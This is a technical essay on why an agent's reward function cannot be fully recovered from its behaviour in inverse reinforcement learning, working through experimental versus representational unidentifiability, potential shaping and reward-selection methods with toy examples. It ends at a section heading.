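# Experimental and Representational Unidentifiability in Reward Inference

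## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Reward inference means working out what an agent wants from how it behaves. A learner watches the agent act, knows what its actions can lead to, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for longer, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people who want to solve it, including a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against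 benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. They all have a record of situations and choices but can't observe the reward, and usually many different reward functions could have produced the same record.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of an agent in a maze that takes a shortest route to a square marked x from wherever it starts, and stays there. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a second square, y, less than x, and pass through y whenever a shortest route to x includes it. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes in that maze, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent settles for y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

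Now suppose we don't know whether x is worth 1 and every other square 0, or x is worth 15 and every other square 5. No arrangement of walls would help us find out. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by ten, with five added. Multiplying changes the unit, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and the agent receives the extra five at every step whatever it does. An agent that always takes a best route therefore has no reason to move differently. Amin and Singh call the doubt about y experimental unidentifiability and the doubt about units representational unidentifiability. The exact line between them is harder to draw than the maze suggests.

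### Decision problems

The maze is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. Its environment is everything except the reward: a set of states (the squares), a set of actions, transition rules that give the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a reward is multiplied by γ for each step the agent has to wait for it.

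Amin and Singh define the reward function R on states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, define it on state-action pairs, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it on transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that results. Within one environment, one can convert a reward on transitions to a reward on state-action pairs simply by averaging over each action's possible outcomes. But the average depends on the transition rules, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages in another.

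A policy π gives the agent's action in each state, or its probability of taking each action. By following a policy the agent traces out a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the policy's long-run value from a starting state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect along the way:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest attainable value. In the maze where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, discounting makes the agent's choice informative. At γ = 0.8, which Amin and Singh use in their simulations, seven more steps multiply a reward by 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. If the other squares are worth nothing, an agent that chooses y must value it at least about a fifth as much as x.

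A world with three places, x, y and z, illustrates these definitions. Their rewards are 1, 0.4 and 0. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current place, then either stays or walks to one of the other two, arriving at the next step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at y forever collects 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 + … = 4. If it walks to x and stays there, it collects 0.4 now and 9 later, for a total of 9.4, so it leaves y for x. By the same arithmetic, it leaves z for x and stays at x once there.

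That is the forward problem, and it has a definite answer. In the inverse problem, the learner knows the three places, the possible walks and γ, and tries to infer the rewards 1, 0.4 and 0 by watching the agent. Closing a path, or making a walk succeed only some of the time, creates a new environment in which the learner can watch the same agent with the same three rewards.

### How the agent chooses and what the learner sees

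To infer reward from behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward produces its actions. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem under that name in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and assumed that the agent behaves optimally. People often do not, and even when they nearly do, the assumption fits data poorly because an optimal policy typically picks a single action in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a model cannot explain why different people in the same observed state make different choices.

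Much later work therefore assumes a noisily optimal agent, which chooses actions by a softmax rule, so that every action has some probability and better actions are more likely. Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. Economists suppose that the agent chooses the best action, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that the agent values randomness itself to some degree. Although this sounds odd as psychology, Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough picture of someone who makes mistakes. Such a traveller, for example, may take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route on which they could miss a connection. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the standard versions of the two accounts give exactly the same choice probabilities, so records of states and actions cannot distinguish between them.

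A learner can find out much more from a noisily optimal agent than from an optimal one. At y, the optimal agent always walks to x, while the noisily optimal agent usually walks to x, sometimes stays put, and occasionally walks to z. How often it does each gives the learner information about the second-best and third-best actions, which the optimal agent never takes.

It also matters whether the learner sees the full policy or only trajectories. Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's paper require the full policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. Amin and Singh consider this too strong an assumption in many settings, and also treat the case where the learner has only a sequence of visited states and the actions taken there. An optimal agent that starts at y walks to x and stays there, so the learner can't see what the agent would do at z without starting it there. A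 noisily optimal agent keeps wandering and eventually returns to every state, so one long trajectory is enough.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Cao and colleagues use this last fact to separate two problems. One is estimating the agent's action probabilities. The learner counts how often the agent took a given action in a given state and divides by the number of visits to that state. As the trajectory grows, this fraction converges to the true probability, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent walked to x on 62 of 100 visits to y, the estimate is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.05. After 10,000 visits, the standard error would be about 0.005. The learner can estimate the transition rules by similar counting if it doesn't already know them.

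The other problem is to determine which reward function produced the probabilities, and it remains even when the learner knows them exactly. If two reward functions lead to the same policy in an environment, any record of behaviour in that environment is equally likely under both, and Kang concludes that no estimator working from such records alone can distinguish them. The learner may still favour one because it is simpler or because it fits what the learner already believes about such agents. That preference comes from the learner's assumptions, and if it is wrong, more data of the same kind will never correct it.

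The same limit applies to learning from small samples. *Fast rates* in statistics are guarantees that error falls quickly as data accumulate, yet *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that, even with the starting distribution and transition rules held fixed, a family of reward functions leads to the same behaviour. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured ambiguity as the volume of reward functions still compatible with a teacher's feedback, first after five pieces of feedback and then in the limit of arbitrarily many. The most useful kind of feedback depended on the amount. Demonstrations of good behaviour shrank the volume most with five pieces, while comparisons between pairs of trajectories did so in the limit. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some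 ambiguity, and Larian and colleagues conclude that "some reward ambiguities are structural rather than data-driven."

Experimental and representational unidentifiability both belong to this second problem. They remain even when the learner knows the agent's policy exactly, but they differ in whether observing the agent in other environments would help.

### Copying the behaviour and recovering the reward

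A learner that only has to reproduce an agent's behavior in the same environment does not need to identify the agent's reward. It can copy the policy directly, which is called imitation learning. Some imitation learning methods do infer a reward, but Skalse and Abate note that for this purpose it hardly matters whether that reward is the agent's own, as long as it helps the learner copy the agent. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the agent, such as a psychologist studying what a mouse in a maze wants.

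Knowing what an agent wants also matters for predicting what it will do when circumstances change. Its policy is a response to particular circumstances, and a different environment may call for a different policy even if the agent's wants stay the same. Robert Lucas made this point about economics in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. He argued that econometric models describe people's decision rules, that those rules are optimal responses to the conditions people face, and that a change in government policy therefore "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." Cao and colleagues give this critique as their reason for wanting to find the specific rewards an agent faces. Any rewards that fit the observed policy would be enough to imitate the agent, but not to predict its behavior in a different environment.

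Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that a statistical summary of past purchases is little help in predicting what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how people with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol makes most Danes better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the estimated preferences being right.

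A learner may also want to act well on the agent's behalf in new circumstances. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, with a reported 16 to 24 per cent gain in route quality. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. After training by an imitation method, the robot failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. With a reward recovered by a method meant to separate the goal from the original mechanics, it developed a new crawling gait.

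Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats with approval. The claim is plausible for the agent's true reward, but it does not extend to every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. In an example from Rawat and Rust, the reward of each action in each state is the logarithm of the probability with which a noisily optimal agent takes it. When the temperature, which sets how random the agent is, equals 1, an agent with these rewards behaves exactly as observed.

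The logarithmic rewards can give wrong predictions when the transition rules change. Under these rewards, every state has a long-run value of zero, counting the value the agent places on randomness. An agent with these rewards would therefore not care where its actions lead, and would keep the same choice probabilities under any transition rules. Suppose that someone swaps two paths out of y, so that the action that used to lead to x now leads to z, and vice versa. An agent that wants x and knows about the swap will usually take the other action. Someone using the logarithmic rewards would predict that it will keep choosing the old action as often as before, and so will usually end up at z.

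## What a single environment reveals: results from 1964 to 2010

The logarithmic rewards are only one of many reward functions that explain the same behaviour. Engineers asked how to find all of them long before anyone spoke of reward inference. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory. An engineer normally starts with a cost function, such as a weighted sum of a ship's squared deviation from its course and the squared effort at the rudder, and computes the control law that minimises it. Kalman started with the control law and asked for all the cost functions it would minimise. He fully analysed only a narrow class of systems, those with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a quadratic cost function and a single control variable.

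Whether a controller is optimal for some cost function depends on which cost functions are allowed. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) added a cross term, a product of the state and the control, to the quadratic cost. They showed that every linear system whose control depends only on the present state is then optimal for some cost of this form. An engineer therefore learns nothing about such a controller from the fact that it is optimal for one of these costs.

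Stuart Russell studied the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in Markov decision processes in 1998. Cao and colleagues report that he recognised the problem as ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a single reward function. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with that behaviour.

### The Ng and Russell condition

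Their result covers an agent whose reward depends only on its state and whose full policy the learner knows. The reward is a column R with one number for each state. For each action a, P_a is a table of transition probabilities, in which row s gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a in s. P_π is the corresponding table for the policy, and its row s is row s of the table for the action π takes in s.

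The value of following the policy from a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state. For all states at once,

V = R + γP_πV, and so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which makes it easier to read. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts at s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by R puts a price on each visit.

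Now let the agent take some action a once and return to its policy afterwards. It collects R(s) either way, because the reward belongs to the place where it already is. Only the continuation differs: it is worth γP_πV after the policy's own action and γP_aV after a. The detour never pays if P_πV is at least P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition, by the same steps as in the lecture slides of Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

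(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A policy is optimal exactly when this condition holds, even though the condition covers only single departures from the policy. If departing twice, or for good, raised the agent's value, a single departure in some state would raise it too. Policy iteration, a standard way of computing optimal policies, relies on this fact. Rawat and Rust describe the procedure as reaching an optimal policy once no change of action improves on the current policy.

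### The shape of the feasible set

With d states and k actions, the condition is a list of d(k − 1) linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each action the policy doesn't take in each state. Each inequality confines R to one side of a plane through the origin, and the feasible set is the region that satisfies all of them. This region is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reward functions in it is also in it.

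The zero reward is always in this set because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward.

Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number keeps it feasible, so the feasible region is an unbounded cone. Amin and Singh bound it by setting a minimum and a maximum reward, which leaves a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assigns rewards to state-action pairs and requires them to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale, but it still allows a constant reward across all pairs.

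The three-place world shows how little the inequalities constrain the reward. γ is still 0.9, and the agent goes to x from any place and stays there. The inverse matrix for this policy contains the following discounted visit counts.

| Starting place | Visits to x | Visits to y | Visits to z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The policy leads to x from everywhere, and the action "go to y" leads to y from everywhere. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first gives 1, −1, 0, so the condition is R(x) − R(y) ≥ 0. In the same way, the action "go to z" gives R(x) − R(z) ≥ 0. All six inequalities are repeats of these two. The discount factor drops out because an agent that goes to y for one step gives up only one step at x.

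So the learner finds out that x is worth at least as much as either y or z. The true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 are consistent with this, but so are 1, 0 and 0.4, and so are three equal rewards. The learner still can't tell whether the agent prefers y to z. If the learner knows that every reward lies between 0 and 1, the possible reward triples fill a cube, and the observation rules out the two thirds of it where y or z is best.

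Rewards on state-action pairs are even more ambiguous. Any policy that picks one action per state is optimal for a reward that gives one unit for the chosen action and nothing for any other. Cao and colleagues mention a reward of this type as a pathological case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives the dimensions of the feasible set. For an optimal agent, the set has as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is nine in the world with three places, so the agent's behaviour rules out some reward functions without reducing the dimension of the space. For two standard models of a noisily optimal agent, the set has only as many dimensions as there are states, which is three.

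### Potential shaping

The inequalities change from one environment to the next. Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, had meanwhile found a way to change the reward that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. They started from shaping, in which a trainer gives small extra rewards on the way to a goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes rewarding a dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, and finally for bringing them. Extra rewards can lead a machine away from the goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a target but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

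The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each transition the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition rules. The reason is visible when one adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory:

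[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, equally discounted, so the two cancel. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left after T steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Klassen points out that the value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount in a given state, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

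If y has a potential of 10, the other two places have 0, and γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from x to y receives an extra 9. If it leaves at the next step, it loses 10, which is a loss of 9 when discounted to the time it set out. If it stays at y forever, it loses 1 at every step, and those losses also have a discounted total of 9, so visiting y brings no net gain either way.

The rewards cancel only if the agent discounts at the rate used in F. An agent that discounts at 0.5 would count the later loss of 10 as only 5, so each visit to y would bring a net gain of 4 and the agent would keep going back. The theorem covers all environments that share a given discount factor.

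Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates it in full: if F is not a potential difference, there are transition rules and a reward R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. For example, a bonus of 1 for every step into y, or for staying there, is not a potential difference. In the world with three places, it raises the reward for staying at y from 0.4 to 1.4 a step, more than the 1 available at x, so the agent moves to y. If x had been worth 3, the agent would have stayed at x despite the bonus. The converse guarantees only that adding F changes the optimal policies for some environment and some reward.

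Unless F is a potential difference, adding it to a reward R can change which route the agent prefers. In that case, there are two endless routes from the same starting state that collect different total amounts of F. If the agent can choose between them and R slightly favours the one that collects less of F, adding F reverses the choice. The original proof required complete freedom to choose the transition rules. Jenner and colleagues reach the same conclusion when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, some permitted environment lets the agent control which one it reaches.

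For reward inference, this means that if rewards may depend on transitions, watching an optimal agent in more environments with the same discount factor will never reveal whether someone has added a shaping term. Whether other observations can reveal it depends on what the reward may depend on. Shaping also doesn't account for all the ambiguity in a single environment, as Cao and colleagues note. For example, raising the reward at z from 0 to 0.2 is not potential shaping, but the agent still goes to x and stays there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies in each particular task.

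### Picking one reward from many

Someone who wants to program a robot needs one reward function, or at least a ranking of the candidates. *Lecture 23*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, describes the usual solution. Because the behaviour does not single out a reward, researchers impose a secondary objective, which varies between studies.

Ng and Russell wanted the reward that most distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. Methods that do this are called maximum-margin methods. In the version taught at Brown University (2024), the learner adds up the advantage of the observed action over each other action in every state, and chooses the feasible reward function that makes this total largest. Doubling the rewards would double the total, so the rewards also need an upper bound. An optional penalty, λ times the summed size of the rewards, favours reward functions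 that are zero in most states.

For the three places, with rewards between 0 and 1, the total advantage is 6R(x) − 3R(y) − 3R(z), so the rule sets y and z to zero. It sets x to 1 if λ is below 6. If λ is above 6, the penalty for rewarding x outweighs the advantage, and the rule returns the zero reward. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines the result. When λ is below 6, the learner assigns y and z the same reward, though the agent values y at 0.4 and z at 0, and no observation supports treating them as equal.

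*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) showed how a learner can perform about as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, with unknown weights. If the learner's policy produces nearly the same discounted feature totals as the expert's, the two policies earn nearly the same reward under any weights of moderate size. The argument covers only the environment in which the learner trained, because the totals may not match in another.

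Maximum-entropy methods, which began with Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, replace the optimal agent with a noisy one. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the average features of the demonstrations, and these methods use the most random one. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so one more unit of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Cao and colleagues compare the general form of this rule with the behaviour of a noisily optimal agent and conclude that it implicitly treats the agent as myopic, choosing by immediate reward alone. On their reading, the rule selects rewards under which every state has the same long-run value. Up to a constant, these are the logarithmic rewards again, which cause the same problems when two paths are swapped.

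Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method keeps the whole feasible set. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution representing the learner's initial beliefs about the reward, and updates it with the agent's actions. Suppose for simplicity that the learner assumes the agent is perfectly optimal and starts with every point in the cube equally likely. After the agent goes to x, the expected reward is 0.75 for x and 0.375 for each of y and z. The odds that y is worth more than z are still even. If the learner had started with two-to-one odds in favour of y, it would have ended with the same odds.

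In general, behaviour cannot change the relative odds of two reward functions that predict the same policy. If a method ranks one above the other, the ranking comes from its prior, penalty or margin. The ranking may still be justified. A psychologist who knows that a hungry mouse cares about little except food has good reason to penalise rewards scattered all over the maze, but that knowledge comes from other mice and other experiments. The benefit of modelling the agent as noisy also depends on the assumption that the agent errs in the way the model describes.

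### An ill-posed problem

By 2010, researchers in machine learning generally regarded reward inference as ill-posed. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had called the large set of rewards that fit the observed behavior "degeneracy", and had offered its selection rule as a heuristic for removing this degeneracy. (Econometrics already had a classical identification result for noisy choosers, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.) Later theorists made the problem well-posed by changing what counts as an answer. As *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) recounts, they seek the entire set of feasible rewards and study how close a set estimated from limited data comes to the true one.

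Almost all of this work took the environment as fixed. Amin and Singh found two earlier studies that had used behaviour from several environments, but neither examined whether the additional environments narrowed down the reward. Both described the problem as ill-posed and settled for predicting or imitating the agent's behaviour.

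## The 2016 division of the ambiguity into two kinds

Amin and Singh wanted to recover the reward itself, and they let the learner choose the environments in which the agent acts. For instance, a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, and a researcher can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. To find out how much choosing the environments helps, Amin and Singh first sorted the ambiguity by its causes.

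Amin and Singh class two causes of the ambiguity as representational unidentifiability. The first is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the one the agent follows. The second is that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are optimal. They class a third cause, lack of evidence, as experimental unidentifiability. The observed behaviour may be optimal under several rewards that would lead the agent to act differently elsewhere.

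The uncertainty about square y in their maze is experimental, and moving the walls narrows it to a range. If every other square is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.8, the maze where the agent settles for y shows that y is worth at least about 0.21 times as much as x. The original maze gives an upper bound, because there the agent leaves y for x. If x is three steps from y, leaving brings 0.8³ × 5 = 2.56 times the reward at x, while staying would bring a further 4 times the reward at y, so y is worth at most 0.64 times as much as x. More mazes could narrow this range, but they could not show how much x is worth, since both bounds are ratios, or that the other squares are worth 0. If those squares were worth 5, the same bounds would apply to the amounts by which x and y exceed 5.

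### Rewards that agree in every environment

Amin and Singh make this precise with a definition. Two reward functions R and R′ on the same states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever its actions, transition rules and discount factor:

OPT(E, R) = OPT(E, R′) for every environment E,

where OPT stands for the whole set of optimal policies. In their view, equivalent rewards are "simply different representations of the same incentives". They prove that R and R′ are equivalent exactly when

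R′ = αR + c

for some positive number α and some number c, which is the same for every state.

One direction of the proof uses Ng and Russell's condition, (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0. Multiplying R by a positive number can't change the sign of the left-hand side, so rescaling is harmless. For the shift, let **c** be a column with the number c in every row, and put it in the place of R:

v = (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹**c**.

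Each row of a transition table adds up to 1, because the agent has to end up somewhere, so multiplying **c** by P_π or by P_a gives **c** back. The inverse matrix equals I + γ(I − γP_π)⁻¹P_π, and substituting this gives

v = (P_π − P_a)**c** + γv = γv.

Since γ is less than 1, v must be zero, so the shift adds nothing to any of the inequalities. In other words, adding c to the reward at every step raises the discounted total by c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does.

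For the other direction, it helps to pick one representative from each family of equivalent rewards. Amin and Singh subtract the lowest reward from all of them and divide by the range:

(R − min R) / (max R − min R).

The worst state then has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The maze where x is worth 15 and every other square 5 becomes the one where x is worth 1 and every other square 0. A constant reward has no range to divide by, so its canonical form is 0 everywhere. By the theorem, two rewards are equivalent exactly when they have the same canonical form. Amin and Singh also use the canonical form to measure error, as the largest difference in any state between the canonical forms of the estimated and the true reward.

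The remaining step is to show that two rewards with different canonical forms lead to different optimal policies in at least one environment. If the rewards differ in which states are best or worst, an environment with two actions that lead to different states is enough. If the best and worst states are the same, the canonical forms must differ at a state in between, and the proof uses a gamble.

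In the world with three places, one reward function gives x, y and z the values 1, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.7 and 0. An environment can distinguish the two if every place offers the same two actions, one leading to y for certain and the other leading to x or z with equal probability. The choice does not affect the agent's later options, so only the reward at the next place matters. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent that values y at 0.4 always takes it and an agent that values y at 0.7 never does. Any probability of reaching x between 0.4 and 0.7 would also work. A learner who can only move walls could not offer such a gamble, but the definition of equivalence covers every environment, including those that nobody could build.

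Experimental unidentifiability means that the feasible set contains rewards with different canonical forms, as it may after one experiment. Each new environment adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow.

### The same uniqueness in utility theory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had reached a very similar result for a person choosing between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to several outcomes. They assumed that the person's preferences obey certain axioms, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general form of the theorem, which is that there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the person does. This function is unique except that it can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted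 by a constant.

The LessWrong entry *utility function* illustrates this with ice cream. The difference in utility between vanilla and chocolate is 60 per cent of the difference between no ice cream and vanilla. Utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 1 for vanilla and 1.6 for chocolate fit this description, and so do 5, 7 and 8.2. On a scale where no ice cream is 0 and chocolate is 1, vanilla is 1/1.6, or 0.625, so the person would be indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 62.5 per cent chance of chocolate with nothing otherwise. The gamble in Amin and Singh's proof measures the reward at y in the same way, by comparing it with a mixture of the best and the worst.

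The two results assign numbers to different things. In a decision problem, an outcome is a whole trajectory, and its utility is the total discounted reward along it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner who knows someone's preferences over all lotteries of trajectories in one environment. As utility theory implies, these preferences determine the totals up to a unit and a shift. But if rewards may depend on transitions, there are many ways to spread the shift over the steps of a trajectory, one for every potential function with the same value at all starting states.

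The simplest potential shaping adds a constant c to the reward at every step, which corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the reward must depend only on the current state, and any state may follow any other, this is the only shaping possible, because any other potential would make the reward depend on the next state.

### Why the constant reward survives

Utility theory doesn't have the problem of the constant reward. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla can't have a constant utility function, because equal utilities would make them indifferent between the two. A constant reward is not behaviourally equivalent to a non-constant one either. In the world with three places, an agent that values x at 1, y at 0.4 and z at 0 has one optimal policy, which is to go to x and stay there. An agent with a constant reward has 27 optimal policies, because all three actions are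 optimal in each of the three places.

No experiment rules out the constant reward, however, because the learner sees only one of the agent's optimal policies each time. When the agent goes to x, the learner finds out that x is at least as good as the alternatives, but not whether it is better.

The constant reward is also the limit of rescaling the true rewards toward zero. Multiplying them by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 gives equivalent rewards. Multiplying by exactly 0 gives a reward that is no longer equivalent but still satisfies the inequalities. With three places, the rewards that are consistent with every possible experiment form a half-plane. Each point in its interior corresponds to a choice of unit and zero point for the true reward, and its edge consists of the constant rewards.

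This limits what any method of reward inference can guarantee. An agent with a constant reward can act exactly like an agent that wants x. Amin and Singh point out that a method that always recognised the indifferent agent would therefore get the agent that wants x wrong. So they revise the definition of identifying a reward. A method succeeds if, for every non-constant true reward, it returns a behaviourally equivalent reward. If the true reward is constant, the method may return anything. They add that researchers usually study agents they believe care about something.

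The revised definition is sensible, but it groups two ambiguities that remain for different reasons. A change of unit can't be detected because the agent would act the same way under either version of the reward. The learner can't rule out the constant reward because it sees too little of what the agent would be willing to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, restate the division, counting only shifts and rescaling as representational and adding a separate kind of ambiguity for agents whose way of planning is unknown. Their version of representational ambiguity better matches the definition of behavioural equivalence.

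A different assumption about how the agent chooses would rule the constant reward out. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent takes each of its optimal actions with positive probability, its policy reveals as much about its reward as the complete set of its optimal policies. If the learner knows that the agent chooses this way, and the agent never goes to z, then z must be worse than x. Assuming a noisily optimal agent would also rule out the constant reward, because all actions would then have the same value and the agent would take them equally often instead of favouring x. Noise also carries information about scale, and Cao and colleagues show that two suitably different environments can then be enough.

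Even without such an assumption, a learner could doubt that the reward is constant. Suppose that indifferent agents pick one of the three actions at random in each place and stick to it. Only one in 27 would then head for x from all three places. If the learner rearranged the paths, only one in 729 would head for x from everywhere both times. An agent that kept heading for x would therefore make the constant reward look less and less likely, though still feasible. But this argument depends on how indifferent agents break ties, which optimality alone does not determine.

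### Adding rewards together

Amin and Singh argue that representational unidentifiability is "in some ways superficial", and Armstrong and Mindermann call it unproblematic because rescaling a reward leaves the order of preference unchanged. They are right about a single agent that acts only on its own reward, but the scale of a reward matters once someone adds that reward to another.

Suppose a learner has watched two people, Ann and Ben, in every possible environment, and must now choose one place for both of them. Ann's rewards for places x, y and z are 1, 0.4 and 0. Ben's are 0, 0.7 and 1. The learner adds up the rewards for each place and picks the one with the highest total, but it could have multiplied either person's rewards by any positive number.

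| Ann's rewards multiplied by | Ben's rewards multiplied by | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Chosen place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | y |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | z |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | x |

All three rows fit everything that Ann and Ben would ever do separately, yet each leads to a different choice of place. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Behaviour shows how each person ranks gambles between places, but not whether Ben cares twice as much as Ann about where they go.

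Using the canonical form for both people, which produces the top row, amounts to assuming that the difference between the best and the worst place matters equally to each of them. That may be fair, but no observation supports it, so the problem remains. The result also depends on which places are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth place, w, which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Ben's range is now twice as wide, so his canonical rewards for x, y and z become 0.5, 0.85 and 1. The totals become 1.5, 1.25 and 1, and the choice moves from y to x, even though neither person wants to go to w and both compare the other three places as they did before.

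The same difficulty arises when a designer adds a learned reward to some other objective. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. The designer can easily write down a reward for parallel parking, but wants to learn courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers from people because it is hard to describe. The weight the car gives to courtesy then depends on the unit of the learned reward, and if it gives courtesy too little weight, it may park successfully but box in neighbouring cars.

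In this case, however, the learner can find out the unit by watching a person do a task with a known reward. Amin and colleagues assume that the person maximises the sum of the known task reward and an unknown reward that stays the same from task to task. In the world with three places, let the task pay 2 for each step at y. Someone whose own rewards are 1, 0.4 and 0 now collects 2.4 a step at y and only 1 at x, so they go to y. Someone with rewards of 10, 4 and 0 collects 6 at y and 10 at x, so they go to x. These two people would behave identically in every environment without the payment, but the learner can find the unit by raising the payment from zero until the person switches from x to y, which happens at 0.6 for the first person and at 6 for the second.

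Amin and colleagues prove that two unknown rewards are equivalent in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. To distinguish two candidates, they choose a task reward that cancels one of them. A person with that reward would be indifferent between all policies, while a person with the other would still prefer some states to others, unless the two candidates differed by the same amount everywhere. The method also works for people who have no preferences of their own, because they follow the task reward, so the paper's guarantee of identification needs no exception for constant rewards.

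All this relies on the person taking the known reward at face value. If the learner paid Ann and Ben in dollars to go to y, it could express each person's rewards in dollars. A dollar may still mean more to Ann than to Ben, so the learner still wouldn't know how to add up their rewards.

### Processes that end

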